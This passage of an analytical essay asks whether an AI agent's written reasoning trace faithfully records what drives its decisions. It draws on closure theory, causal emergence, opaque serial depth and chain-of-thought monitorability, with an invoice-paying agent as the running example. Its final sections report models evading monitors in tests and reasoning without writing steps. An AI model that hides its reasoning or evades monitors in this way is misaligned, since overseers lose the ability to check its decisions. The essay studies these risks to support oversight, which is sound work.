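The calculation also assumes that nothing earlier in the trace helps the reader guess the wording. Informational closure allows the reader to use the whole coarse past. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a process cycles through a, b, c, d and back to a, and the reader sees A for the first two states and B for the other two. The reader's record is A, A, B, B, A, A and so on. The reader can't predict the next letter from the latest one alone but can from the latest two, so the level is closed.

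Similarly, the third agent might mention the supplier's country in its trace and later use the second wording only if the supplier is foreign. A reader who remembered the country could then forecast as well as someone who saw the tokens, and the leak would disappear. That reader might also conclude that the agent is wary of foreign suppliers, when it is the wording that changes the decision.

A leak is hard to measure from old records because most long traces occur only once, and Rosas and colleagues concede that ε-machines are hard to estimate for large systems. If a tester can run the agent, it is easier to give call 2 each wording many times and count the holds. With 100 runs of each wording, the standard errors would be about 0.03 and 0.05, small enough to tell a hold rate of 0.1 from one of 0.5.

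### Computational closure and lumpable chains

The coarse process Z is *computationally closed* if merging states of the ε-machine that predicts the detailed process X gives the states of Z's own ε-machine. A scientist could then get the best theory of the coarse data by simplifying the best theory of the detailed data. Like causal abstraction, this condition requires a diagram to commute, but it involves no interventions.

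Theorem 2 of Rosas and colleagues proves that causal closure implies computational closure, provided that f reads only the present detailed state. A trace meets this proviso if the present state is the whole sequence so far. The reverse implication fails, as they show with a chain of four states:

| Present state | Letter the reader sees | Next state, with equal probability | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
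| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |

If all four states are equally likely at the start, the letters look like tosses of a fair coin. The best forecast from past letters is always 50%, so the ε-machine of the letters has only one state. Merging all the states of the detailed machine produces this same one-state machine, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the number can predict the next letter with certainty, so the leak is a full bit per step. A reader of such a trace would attribute to chance an outcome that hidden detail determines. Computational closure is therefore too weak a standard for a trace.

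The difference is closely related to an older question about Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Merging states usually destroys this property. A chain is *strongly lumpable* for a given merging if the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. It is *weakly lumpable* if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The four-state chain is only weakly lumpable. If it always starts in state 1, the next letter is always A.

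Causal states always form a Markov chain, even if the process they come from does not. Rosas and colleagues use this in Theorem 3 to show that informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the causal states, and computational closure to weak lumpability. The theorem assumes that the process has the same statistics at all times. For the strong case, it also assumes that the chain can get from any causal state to any other and is not periodic. A trace that starts with a task, grows with every token and then stops does not meet these assumptions.

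The practical test for strong lumpability still makes sense for a trace. The test is whether all strings with the same meaning have the same probability of leading to each later meaning. If they do, the meanings are closed, and this depends on the agent, not on the mix of invoices. A level that is only weakly lumpable might work on this year's invoices but fail when the company takes on new suppliers.

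A standard model of gas diffusion passes the test. It has two connected chambers, and at each step it picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are in the first chamber, not on which ones. With 40 molecules, about a trillion arrangements can therefore be reduced to 41 counts without making predictions of the count any less accurate.

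Rosas and colleagues also find closure in a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and recalls the one closest to its input. The probabilities for its next state depend only on how similar its present state is to each stored pattern, so these similarities form a closed level. But the closure is built in, because a formula sets the network's connections directly from the stored patterns, which is not how a language model gets its weights.

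Most ways of grouping a Markov chain's states are not lumpable. But grouping strings by meaning is not arbitrary, and a model trained on human writing is likely to treat paraphrases alike. So the leak is probably small in many cases, but we can't assume it is zero.

### Closed levels that explain nothing

Some levels are closed for uninteresting reasons. A part of the system that is pure noise passes the test because no detail about the rest of the system improves predictions of that part. If an agent puts a random reference number at the top of each note, the reference numbers form a closed level, but a reader who followed only them would learn nothing about payments. Merging everything into a single state also passes, because nothing is left to predict. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) criticises consistency criteria in general for letting this case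 through.

Quantities that never change are also closed. If an agent always writes in the language of the invoice, you can predict the language of the whole trace perfectly from its first sentence. The simplest safeguard against all these cases is to require the level to include the decision the reader wants to understand.

Rosas and colleagues point out a related problem with counting closed levels. If a system contains two copies of one process, each copy is a closed level, so both are counted. They propose treating levels with the same ε-machine as one computation. That is sensible for counting computations, but a reader of traces may need to know which copy the agent uses. For example, call 1 might write its note twice, once in English and once as a line of structured data, and call 2 might use only the data. The English would predict the decision perfectly, but editing it would not change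 the decision.

The layout agent shows why closure estimated from observation does not guarantee closure under intervention. In the original example, the invoices with an odd layout are exactly those that are too large or come from unknown suppliers. Every note with a known supplier and an amount of up to 500 therefore gives the amount without decimals, and every other note includes them. For a clerk who knows what the note means, the format adds no information, so the measured leak is zero. Yet adding ".00" to a note for 420 from a known supplier makes the agent hold the invoice instead of paying it.

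Rosas and colleagues write that causal states support claims about what would happen under different conditions only if X describes a fully observed system, or equivalently if its probabilities still hold under interventions. Otherwise, the states are a best guess from the available data. For the layout agent, even a complete record of the tokens would not be enough to support such claims, because no note in it combines a known supplier, a small amount and decimals.

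### Conditional irrelevance

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher Woodward defines a similar idea directly in terms of interventions. Suppose that some high-level variables make a difference to an effect. The low-level details are *conditionally irrelevant* to that effect if, when the high-level variables are fixed at chosen values, changing the details in any way consistent with those values never changes the effect. For example, at a given temperature, how the individual molecules of a gas move makes almost no difference to its pressure.

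For the clerk, this means fixing the amount at 420 and the supplier's status at "known", and then changing the wording, the order and the format of the note. In the layout agent, the format fails at once, although the measured leak was zero. In the third agent, the wording fails whether call 1 uses the second form half the time or once in 100 notes. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) expresses the requirement as an equation:

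P(decision | do(note 1)) = P(decision | do(note 2))

for any two notes with the same reading, where "do" marks an intervention. If the equation fails, no single prediction fits both notes. The best compromise between hold probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3, which is wrong by 0.2 either way.

The same definition also requires different high-level values to have different effects. This rules out levels with pointless distinctions, but it is too strict for a trace. In the plain agent, a note for 620 from a known supplier and a note for 420 from a stranger both lead to a hold, so the requirement would merge them. The clerk would be left with one variable, "payable or not", which predicts every decision but doesn't show whether the amount or the supplier was the reason for a hold.

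Conditional irrelevance depends on the effect being explained. Woodward notes that temperature and pressure explain much of how a gas behaves, but its specific heat, the heat needed to warm it by a degree, depends on quantum mechanics. Similarly, an agent's wording might not affect whether it pays a supplier but greatly affect the tone of its email to them. A tester should therefore name the behaviour before claiming that the trace is closed.

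It can also hold to a degree. Woodward would accept details that are irrelevant for almost all values or for the most likely values, or that have only a small remaining effect. Relaxing the requirement makes some interventions on the high-level variable ambiguous, because their result then depends on how somebody carries them out. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's work, also allows a level to be partly independent, so that some details matter and others do not. If the format of the number matters but the word order doesn't, the clerk can add the format as a variable and ignore the word order.

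There may be no small set of variables that works. Woodward calls this "causal leakage" across levels and gives the example of a model of depression that needs genetic risk, self-esteem and substance abuse together. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) is more pessimistic, arguing that the coarse variables people discuss in real life often behave like total cholesterol, and that even a weak consistency condition may be hard to find for them.

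Designers of agents have an advantage over most scientists here because they can limit how messages vary. Woodward reports a remark by the philosopher Bill Wimsatt that if an animal can perceive only coarse differences in a predator, those differences are what affect its behaviour. A company could get the same result by having a program read the amount and the supplier's status from the note, discard everything else, and pass the two values to call 2 in one fixed format. Both "420" and "420.00" would then reach call 2 as the same tokens, so how the amount was written in the note could no longer affect the decision. This works only if call 2 has no other source of information about the invoice, and it doesn't limit variation in the reasoning inside a single call, where the model works directly on its own words.

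## What causal emergence can and cannot show about a trace

The description of a closed level includes everything that matters for that level's future. The bolder theory of *causal emergence* holds that the causes in a coarse description can be stronger than those in the full detail. If this were true of traces, a reader would have a reason besides brevity to prefer "the agent paid because the amount was small" to an account of the activations. The claim depends on how one measures causal strength, and most of the dispute is about the measure.

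### Effective information

Take a system with n states, and write the probabilities of moving from one state to each possible next state as a row. An experimenter sets the system to every state equally often and records what follows. The average of the n rows, or mean row, gives the probabilities for the next state when nobody knows which state the experimenter chose. *Effective information* (EI) is the average divergence of the rows from the mean row:

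EI = (1/n) × Σ D(row of state i ‖ mean row)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two rows p and q, it is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all next states, in bits. If a state's row equals the mean row, D is zero, and putting the system in that state makes no difference to what happens next.

EI depends on two properties and on the number of states:

determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty of the rows) / log₂ n

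degeneracy = 1 − (uncertainty of the mean row) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same few successors, which makes it hard to infer where the system started from where it ended up.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) calls determinism minus degeneracy the *effectiveness* of a system. EI is effectiveness multiplied by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. A switch that fully controls a light bulb and a dial that fully controls 256 levels of brightness are equally effective, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. Grouping states always reduces log₂ n, so EI can rise only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls. In the original theory, causal emergence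 is this rise in EI.

### Hoel's eight-state chain

In Hoel's simplest example, states 1 to 7 each move to one of states 1 to 7 with probability 1/7, and state 8 stays where it is. Every entry in the mean row is 1/8. For each of the first seven states,

D = 7 × (1/7) × log₂[(1/7)/(1/8)] = log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193

and for state 8, D = log₂ 8 = 3. The average is

EI = (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.544 bits

which Hoel gives as 0.55. Merging states 1 to 7 leaves two states that both stay put. The mean row is then (1/2, 1/2), each state diverges from it by log₂ 2 = 1, and EI is 1 bit. The size has fallen from 3 bits to 1, but effectiveness has risen from 0.18 to 1.

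An experimenter who sets the system to state 3 can't predict which of the seven states will come next, but knows it won't be state 8. The gain comes from keeping the part the experimenter controls and dropping the noise. Grouping the seven states loses no information that would help predict the next state, because they have identical transition probabilities.

### A grouping that hides a difference

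Now suppose that state 7 moves to state 8 with probability 1/2 and to each of states 1 to 7 with probability 1/14. The mean row then has 13/112 for each of states 1 to 7 and 3/16 for state 8.

| Starting state | Probability of each of states 1–7 | Probability of state 8 | Divergence from the mean row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 1–6 | 1/7 | 0 | log₂(16/13) ≈ 0.300 |
| 7 | 1/14 | 1/2 | ½ log₂(8/13) + ½ log₂(8/3) ≈ 0.357 |
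| 8 | 0 | 1 | log₂(16/3) ≈ 2.415 |

EI = (6 × 0.300 + 0.357 + 2.415) / 8 ≈ 0.571 bits

Hoel's method sets the grouped state by setting each of its seven members equally often and averaging the results. Only state 7 can leave the group, and it moves to state 8 with probability 1/2, so the group moves to state 8 with probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. The two rows of the grouped transition matrix are (13/14, 1/14) and (0, 1), and their mean is (13/28, 15/28).

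D(group) = (13/14) log₂ 2 + (1/14) log₂(2/15) ≈ 0.721

D(state 8) = log₂(28/15) ≈ 0.900

EI = (0.721 + 0.900) / 2 ≈ 0.811 bits

So there is still causal emergence, of about 0.24 bits. But the grouped description gives a 7% chance of moving to state 8, which is wrong for every state in the group, because the actual chance is 50% from state 7 and zero from the other six. The level is not closed, so causal emergence does not imply closure.

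Searching for the highest EI makes this worse. A third description groups states 1 to 6 and keeps state 7 separate. It is closed, because the six merged states have identical rows. Its rows are (6/7, 1/7, 0) for the group, (3/7, 1/14, 1/2) for state 7 and (0, 0, 1) for state 8. The mean row equals the row for state 7, so state 7 contributes nothing, while the group and state 8 contribute 1 bit each. Averaging over the three states gives an EI of 2/3 bits, so the search would select the description that hides the exit instead.

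The same could happen with an agent that has seven ways of writing "nothing suspicious so far", one of which makes it hold the invoice half the time.

### From 2013 to Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced the theory in 2013. Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, describe the original idea as finding the scale at which EI peaks and treating that scale as the most causally relevant. (*Reconciling emergences*, a 2020 paper by other researchers, uses the name "causal emergence" for a different theory.)

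In a 2016 paper, Hoel explained the gain by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. A sender can get more information through such a channel by using only signals that the receiver can reliably tell apart. Similarly, a coarse description uses only interventions whose effects can be reliably told apart, and Hoel likens it to an error-correcting code.

The paper also allowed descriptions that leave out states. In one example, six states move completely at random and two stay put. EI is 0.63 bits for all eight states and 1 bit for the last two alone. Leaving out the six may be sensible when they are irrelevant noise. With a trace, however, an analyst could raise the score by dropping the notes to which the agent responds unpredictably, which are the ones a reader most needs to know about.

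Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested whether causal emergence appears only when measured with EI. They examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Nearly all of them combine how probable the effect is given the cause (sufficiency) with how improbable it is without the cause (necessity). All the measures showed emergence in some conditions, and EI was the most conservative.

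This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one formula. But the test system had 16 states in two groups of eight, and always jumped from one group to the other. As Comolatti and Hoel note, the grouped description of this system is consistent with the detailed one however noisy the individual states are. So we can't infer from this result how often emergence favours a grouping that hides something.

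*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops the factor log₂ n from EI and compares effectiveness alone, because EI misses some cases of emergence. For example, suppose that eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its own block. Grouping each block into one state leaves EI at 1 bit but raises effectiveness from 1/3 to 1. The new version also follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and assigns each scale the gain it adds, whereas the earlier version picked a single best scale.

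The third change, which matters most here, is that Hoel now discards any grouping that is inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. The test starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and rejects the grouping if the probabilities ever differ. The three-state description of the altered chain would pass. The two-state description would fail at the first step, because it gives state 7 a 7% chance of moving to state 8 when the actual chance is 50%.

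In the journal version of *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) adds that consistency and closure show only that a coarse description is valid, not that it contributes any causal strength of its own. That is right, and the altered chain shows that causal strength does not establish validity either. Validity and causal strength need separate tests, and a trace should be tested for validity first.

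*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from a single path to every possible grouping of states (4,140 groupings for eight states). The paper assumes the analyst already knows all the transition probabilities.

### The objection to equal weights

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the equal weights have nothing to do with the system under study. The detailed experiment on Hoel's chain sets state 8 one time in eight, while the grouped experiment sets it half the time, and this difference accounts for the whole gain. If state 8 is set equally often at both levels, the two descriptions carry the same information, 0.544 bits when it is set one time in eight and 1 bit when it is set half the time.

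In the altered chain, setting state 8 one time in eight gives 0.371 bits for the two-state description and 0.571 bits for the detailed one. The 0.2-bit difference is the leak, measured in the same way as for the agent with two wordings. So weighting the states equally at each level can make a loss of information look like a gain.

Varley and Hoel accept that the total information shared between a system's past and future never rises at a coarser scale. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson repeats his remark that he found hardly anything in one of Hoel's essays that an orthodox reductionist would dispute.

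Hoel and Comolatti have several replies. One, in the 2016 paper, is that nature may also drive a system with a regular pattern of inputs, and that this pattern may match a coarse description. Eberhardt and Lee answer that this establishes only potential emergence, since whether a real system receives such inputs is an empirical question. Comolatti and Hoel also tested for emergence using the frequencies with which the system visits its states, and using interventions limited to states similar to the actual one. They found it in both cases, except that overall EI showed none under the system's own frequencies.

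In the 2025 paper, Hoel argues that weights ought to differ between scales. Otherwise, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. Hoel also reports that effectiveness can rise even when both scales are weighted by the system's own frequencies. This second reply is correct but weaker than it sounds, because effectiveness is shared information divided by log₂ n, and grouping reduces n. In Hoel's first chain, with state 8 set one time in eight at both levels, the information stays at 0.544 bits while effectiveness triples from 0.181 to 0.544, because the divisor falls from 3 to 1.

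Equal weights make even less sense for text. A note of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10³⁰ possible forms, nearly all of them gibberish, so an EI that counted each form equally would mostly measure how the agent responds to gibberish. In Comolatti and Hoel's example of the problem, your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and under equal weights her watering it counts as just as likely as your friend doing so. They recommend interventions close to what actually happened, which for a trace would mean notes the agent might well have written. The result would then depend on which notes the tester included, as the mean error does.

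### Ambiguous interventions and the choice of time step

Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that setting a system to a grouped state is ambiguous, because the states in the group can have different effects. If one state leaves a caged animal alive and another kills it, the averaging rule describes the animal as half dead. They compare such groups to total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL even though the two affect heart disease differently.

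Eberhardt and Lee criticize a second chain of Hoel's, in which the seven merged states have different transition probabilities. None of those states ever leads to state 8, so they differ only in where they move within the group. Setting the group is therefore unambiguous for anyone who cares only about the grouped outcome. Eberhardt and Lee partly allow for this when they say that a coarse effect permits a coarse cause.

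Their own three-state example is more convincing. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, state 2 does so with probability 0.1, and state 3 stays put. EI is 0.6787 bits with the three states kept separate and 0.6788 bits with states 1 and 2 merged, so the theory favors merging them even though state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3. The consistency test in Causal Emergence 2.0 answers this objection, since the merger would fail it. But exact consistency is rare, and a test that allows no difference at all would probably reject most readings of a real trace.

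Eberhardt and Lee also show that the best grouping can depend on the time step. In another three-state chain, merging two of the states gives the highest EI over one step, but keeping all three separate gives the highest EI over two. Grouping the states and then looking two steps ahead gives a different model from doing the same in the reverse order. The same problem would arise for a trace, where a step could be a token, a sentence or a whole call, because the theory gives no rule for choosing among them.

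Dewhurst (2020) objects in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that any intervention on a coarse variable is also an intervention on the details beneath it. A higher EI therefore shows only that the coarse description is more informative for our purposes, not that the coarse level has causal powers of its own. Comolatti and Hoel reply that emergence appears in many accepted measures of causation, and that whether "stronger" means more power, more information or a better explanation depends on the measure. Readers of traces don't need to settle this, because they need only Dewhurst's weaker claim that a coarse description helps people to predict and intervene.

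### What EI would say about the clerk's note

None of these papers applies causal emergence to a language model. Their examples are small chains and networks of logic gates. Hoel's 2025 paper suggests that the theory could help with AI interpretability and safety, for instance in analysing deep neural networks at several scales. It also cites earlier work in which EI changed as artificial neural networks learned.

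The theory offers some support for reading a trace by its meaning. An agent's decision may be predictable even when the exact words of its next sentence are not. If many wordings of "the supplier is known" all lead to the same decision, a coarse description that records only the note's meaning and the decision captures what someone can control by editing the note, as in Hoel's first chain. Including the individual tokens would then add mostly noise.

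But EI can't show that the words mean what the reader thinks they mean, because it depends only on probabilities, not the names of the states. The plain agent pays if the supplier is known and the amount is within the limit, and holds in the other three combinations. If a tester sets the four combinations equally often, EI is 0.81 bits. An agent that held the first kind of invoice and paid the other three would also have an EI of 0.81 bits, although the clerk would be wrong about every invoice. Similarly, the function that adds 10 to every Catalan number has the same EI as the original.

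Maximising EI would also favour the single variable "payable or not", which leaves out the reason for a hold. If the tester sets the variable's two values equally often, EI rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. This description is closed, so even Causal Emergence 2.0 would give no reason to reject it.

A very low score is more informative. In the layout agent, suppose the tester sets the four combinations equally often and uses decimals in half the notes for each. Every combination then leads to payment half the time, so the clerk's variables have an EI of zero, while the number format has an EI of 1 bit. With that mix of notes, setting the amount or the supplier's status makes no difference to the decision, so the clerk's explanation must be wrong.

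## Look for influences that bypass the readable text

The layout agent responds to something in the note that means nothing to the clerk. An agent can also respond to things that are not in the note at all. Both are *leaks*, influences on the decision that do not pass through the clerk's variables. Anyone who thinks to look for the number format can see it in the note. A tester can't find influences outside the text by studying notes, and has to start from what each part of the agent can receive.

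### When call 2 can see the invoice

Until now, call 2 has read only the note and the standing instruction. Suppose an engineer adds the invoice to its input, to help with unusual cases. Call 2 might go on using the note, or it might read the amount from the invoice and ignore the note. As long as call 1 copies the amount correctly, the decisions will be the same either way. To find out which it does, a tester has to make the note and the invoice disagree. For a known supplier, the predictions are:

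| Amount on the invoice | Amount in the note | Decision if call 2 uses the note | Decision if call 2 uses the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 420 | pay | pay |
| 420 | 620 | hold | pay |
| 620 | 420 | pay | hold |
| 620 | 620 | hold | hold |

Ordinary records contain only the top and bottom rows. If the test results match the last column, the clerk's model needs an arrow from the invoice to the decision in place of the one from the note's amount. Call 2 might also use both the invoice and the note's amount, for example by holding every invoice that disagrees with its note. In that case, the model needs both arrows.

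Invoice text other than the amount and supplier, such as "Final reminder", might make call 2 more likely to pay. When call 2 saw only the note, that text could affect the decision only by changing what call 1 wrote. Now that call 2 also sees the invoice, the text can affect the decision without changing the note. The tester should also vary the rest of the invoice while keeping the amount, the supplier and the note the same.

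A model that reasons and answers in a single call can always answer directly from the question without using the reasoning in between, because it receives the original prompt again for every new token. The designer of a two-call agent can prevent this by withholding the invoice from call 2, but there is no equivalent within a single call.

### Other routes and how to test for them

The original input is one of six routes worth checking.

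| Route | Test | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Later calls can see the original input | Change the input and keep the note | The decision changes |
| Computation inside a call | Ask for the decision with no written reasoning | The decision stays the same |
| Hidden state passed between steps | Keep the text and swap in the hidden state from another run | The decision changes |
| Tokens that only make room for computation | Replace the reasoning with as many meaningless tokens, then with nothing | The decision survives the replacement but not the removal |
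| Unlogged memory or tool output | Keep the logged text, and clear the memory or change the tool's reply | The decision changes |
| A summary shown in place of the raw trace | Compare the summary with the raw tokens | The summary omits a step that affects the decision |

A language model can easily compare 420 with 500, so call 2 may reach the decision to pay before it writes any reasoning. If it reaches the same decision without written reasoning, it doesn't need the trace. It may still use the trace when there is one, and checking that requires editing the reasoning or testing the activations.

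Tokens can help a model even if they mean nothing. Suppose a model writes twenty dots before it answers. The network does some computation at each dot, and later positions can use the results. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps, because results still have to move up through the same fixed number of layers and the dots carry nothing back to the first layer. A sentence such as "Let me think about this carefully" could serve the same purpose, and a reader couldn't tell from the words whether it did.

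Memory and tools are easier to deal with if the log is complete. If the agent keeps a file on suppliers that the clerk never sees, it may seem to treat identical invoices differently. The surrounding software should record what the file and the tools returned, because the agent's own account of its tool use is part of the trace being checked.

The displayed summary has no effect on the decision, so it can fail only by being an inaccurate or incomplete record. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has hidden the raw reasoning since its o1-preview model, mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure". A model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to leave things out. That is a good reason to hide the raw reasoning, but any cause that appears there and not in the summary is a leak from the customer's point of view, and only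 the company can compare the two.

### Looping and carried state

Two changes to the transformer are both called "recurrent" or "latent" reasoning, and they affect a trace in different ways.

A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that the model still passes no more hidden state between positions than an ordinary transformer does. Its activations depend only on the tokens so far, so the token sequence stays closed, but the model does more computation between visible tokens.

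Other designs carry hidden state forward from one token to the next. In *continuous latent chain of thought*, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model doesn't choose a token at every step. It takes the vector of activations from its last layer and feeds it straight back in as the next input. What comes next then depends on two things:

next output = M(text so far, hidden vector)

This breaks closure at the token level, because two runs can show the same text and continue differently. For example, one may have taken three silent steps and the other thirty. Somebody reading only the text could not recompute the vector, although an engineer with the model's weights and a record of every step often could.

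Carried state also complicates editing. If a tester deletes a sentence from the trace but leaves the old vector in place, the agent may keep acting on the deleted sentence, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a concept from complexity theory, circuit depth, to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do between visible tokens. The network's calculation is broken into simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. These operations form a *circuit*, and its depth is the longest chain of operations from input to output. Operations that run side by side add nothing to the depth. Counting layers would give only a rough answer, because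 engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so a network's depth is defined as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the network's function. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, an enormous but shallow lookup table could replace a network of any depth.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

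- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a function. Adding in pairs takes 2 steps, so the total is 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n steps.

The analyst marks some points in a language model's computation as interpretable, normally the input, the output and every token in between. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth of computation between marked points. Finding the smallest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. This comes to 11,662 at the maximum length the model accepts, and doubling the length adds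 only 20 steps. The bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 4,490.

Sequence length matters much more in a recurrent network than in a standard transformer, because hidden state also moves along the sequence. With L layers, T tokens and activation vectors of length D, the depth of a standard transformer grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), and that of a recurrent network in proportion to (L + T) log D, which is linear in T rather than logarithmic.

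The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published its own version in 2026, called NLS depth, with a fixed rule for which points count as interpretable. The model must output text there, and must have learned to do so by imitating human-made material such as prose or code. Its developers must not have added tokens with new, invented meanings or turned the text into a carrier for some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

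L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. An invented model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a sequence of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Three changes to it have very different effects:

| Version of the model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5,160 |
| Sequence twice as long | 5,220 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 10,320 |
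| 1,000 latent steps in a row | 5,160,000 |

Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. These figures are not directly comparable with the bounds for Gemma, because Redwood Research's circuits allow any function of two 32-bit values as a single step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth because of long chains of operations that each take very little compute, which Redwood Research attributes to a flaw in the definition of depth.

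If an agent's model calls exchange only text and its memories are text, every hidden chain ends at the next token, so the whole agent has the same depth as a single pass through its model, however long it runs. If the agent stores memories as vectors and reads them later, the chain continues through them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth as unbounded. Redwood Research doesn't count a computer that the agent uses through tools as part of the system, so the clerk can't learn anything about an unlogged tool from a low depth.

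### Must long reasoning appear in the trace?

These depth limits support an argument for trusting traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". In a standard transformer, results move only upward through the layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a token. If a task needs a chain of steps longer than the opaque serial depth, part of that chain has to pass through the tokens.

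The argument applies only to tasks that have no shortcut. Complexity theorists widely believe that such tasks exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under standard conjectures, an ordinary algorithm can solve some problems in reasonable time even though no low-depth circuit can. One such problem is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. This result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't identify the point at which a particular model has to start writing out its reasoning.

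Even when the argument applies, it shows only that the computation passes through tokens, which people may not be able to read. The function that adds 10 to every Catalan number passes each result through its tokens, as the argument requires, but still misleads anyone who takes them at face value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that no precise definition of "interpretable" exists. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens alone, or looking at what training rewarded. Learning from human writing favours ordinary meanings, as Levy and colleagues also argue, but training a model to get right answers gives it a separate incentive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think traces are probably still quite interpretable, but that much more training for right answers could change that.

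NLS depth doesn't close this gap. Under Redwood Research's rule, tokens still count as interpretable even if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has made the trace illegible. The rule is deliberate, because the measure is meant to compare architectures before anyone trains them. A ceiling of 17,000 therefore limits the computation between tokens, but the model could still do any amount of reasoning that a reader can't follow.

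The argument doesn't apply to many decisions. The invoice decision requires one comparison and one look at a word, which fits easily into a single pass. In a long task, only the long chain of reasoning has to go through the tokens. An agent that audits a company's suppliers might need to write pages of calculations, yet decide in one unwritten step to treat a particular supplier leniently. It could reach that decision again at every token.

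The limit may also be too high. The post on Astra's architecture quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts in circuit complexity about this kind of reasoning. They agreed that a limit on depth has to be very low to be much use, and Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post takes this to mean hundreds of layers. If the experts are right, opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing architectures than for concluding that a given model must have written its reasons down.

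### Monitorability in late 2026

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its trace. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a monitor may need only one suspicious remark to catch an agent, while a faithful trace has to describe the causes of the agent's behavior correctly. But both are at risk if a model can do more without writing anything down.

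In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to in tests. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

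OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The necessity argument would predict this, since a model has to write out some of its reasoning when a task needs more sequential steps than it can do internally. The finding gives little reassurance about short decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice.

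In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which AISI published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models before release and found that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out steps, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

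The times are estimates of difficulty, and the result would overstate Astra's ability if similar problems were in its training data. Mathematics also differs from the everyday judgements most agents make. Still, a model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing could take many steps that never appear in its notes. A company that replaces the model in its invoice agent should repeat its tests, even if the new notes look the same as the old ones.

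### What is known about the causes

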